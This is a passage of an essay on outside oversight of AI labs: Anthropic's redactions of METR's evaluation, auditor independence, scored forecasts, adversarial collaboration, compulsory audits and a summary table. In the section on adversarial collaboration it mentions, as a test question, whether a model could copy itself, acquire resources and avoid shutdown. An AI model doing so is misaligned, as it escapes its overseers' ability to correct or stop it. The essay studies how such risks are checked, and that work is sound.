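Anthropic could redact any information in METR's assessment that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only tell readers that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the full report ran to about 100 pages. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages of data or computing power that might slow further progress, so readers can't see why METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months.

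Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

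That is a good reason, and an unbiased company might have given it, but it is also very convenient. The more a lab speeds up AI research, the stronger the case against it becomes, and the more reason it has to keep its methods secret. Only Anthropic and METR know whether each redaction was necessary. Under the newer terms for embedded evaluators, METR could at least dispute redactions it thought were unnecessary.

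Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a bad result. Still, the check would have helped outsiders judge the company's theory of change, which depends on Anthropic using its position at the frontier for safety.

### Who chooses the evaluator

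METR's refusal to take AI companies' money removes the most obvious stake and leaves others. During the project one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. The labs choose their own evaluators, and one that wants to come back has a reason to be tactful even if nobody pays it.

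In the auditor experiment, auditors were slightly more lenient when they imagined that the audited company had hired them. Evidence from real audits in the Indian state of Gujarat is much stronger. Large factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

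Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. The new system made such false reports about 80 percent less likely, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random.

AI labs could try the same arrangement, with each paying into a fund. An independent body would draw an evaluator by lot from a list of qualified groups, so that no group's next job depended on the company it had just assessed. The list would be short for now, since few groups can do the work and METR already works with both companies. A regulator can also pay for expertise directly. METR, for example, gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

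### Opponents who work together and forecasts that count

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean, so neither side can dismiss the method after seeing the answer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 percent.

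Neither group moved much toward the other. Both groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence will settle the matter soon. However, the exercise showed that most of the disagreement was about the longer term rather than the next few years, which months of public argument might never have revealed.

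Scored forecasts work on a smaller scale. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that each time a lab publishes a safety method, its leaders predict a 90 percent chance that a rival will adopt it within a year, and rivals adopt 60 percent of the methods in that time. The leaders' average score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If they had predicted 60 percent, it would have been 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. After 20 or 30 such forecasts, colleagues could see whether the errors favored the lab.

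Past forecasts can also help outsiders judge an evaluator. METR's staff found a dramatic speed-up at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Confirmation bias is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

The organization can still undermine forecast scoring by choosing easy questions or never publishing the scores. Nobody can score a forecast of R₀, the risk in a world where the lab didn't exist. But forecasts about whether rivals will copy the lab's methods or how they will react to a launch can be scored, and someone who has been badly wrong about those probably deserves less trust on R₀ too.

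### Audits that a company can't refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far agreed only to voluntary checks, which either company could end. The European Union's AI Act already allows compulsory audits. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can fine a company that refuses access. These enforcement powers began in August 2026.

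American law is weaker. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual outside audits of the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's 2025 law requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, including auditing and embedded evaluators, but no federal law yet requires either.

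Congress could see what METR saw without passing a new law. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. Lawmakers could read the redacted evidence in private, which would largely address McCandlish's worry about helping rivals.

Compulsory audits require regulators to find people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the labs, want to, or have friends there. Companies can also influence what the law requires auditors to check. Anthropic's leaked draft, for example, would have overridden state rules on outside evaluation. As a result, auditors may check carefully that a lab has followed its own procedures without assessing whether those procedures are any good.

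An audit law would at least apply to every company at once. A company that voluntarily delays a launch risks losing customers to rivals that don't, but the risk is much smaller if an auditor can delay any company's launch on the same grounds.

Most of these checks address what an organization does once it has money and staff. They do little for the small group that wanted to persuade companies to slow down but never found an investor. The table shows how each check relates to the four channels through which an organization's interests shape its strategy.

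| Check | Funding | Careers | Founding story | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses, considering the opposite | Can't change which plans investors like | Can improve a person's judgment, but not what changing her mind would cost her | Can reach it if staff ask whether the organization should exist | Can't change the cost of a delay |
| Sincere dissent | Can't reach it | Can help only if dissenters stay | Can reach it | Can expose weak excuses for a launch |
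| Disclosure | Can warn outsiders | Can reveal shares, but not friendships or pride | Can't reach it | Can warn outsiders |
| Stopping rule with an outside judge | Can't reach it, and may put investors off | Can spare staff the decision | Can reach it if the rule names a result that would end the plan | Can reach it if the company can't rewrite the rule |
| Public benefit status and the trust | Can't remove the need for investors | Can put directors without a stake in charge, but can't stop staff from leaving | Can reach it if directors are willing to question the strategy | Can permit a costly delay, but rarely force one |
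| Embedded evaluators | Can't reach it | Can bring in people without shares, though some may want jobs | Can't reach it unless they may ask about strategy | Can expose a rushed launch, but can't stop it |
| Adversarial collaboration and scored forecasts | Can give donors a track record to compare | Can show whose errors favor their employer | Can test its checkable claims, but not R₀ | Can test claims that sales improve safety |
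| Compulsory audits | Can make careless plans less profitable, but can't fund the alternatives | Can reach it if auditors don't expect jobs at the labs | Can't reach it | Can reach it best, by holding rivals to the same standard |
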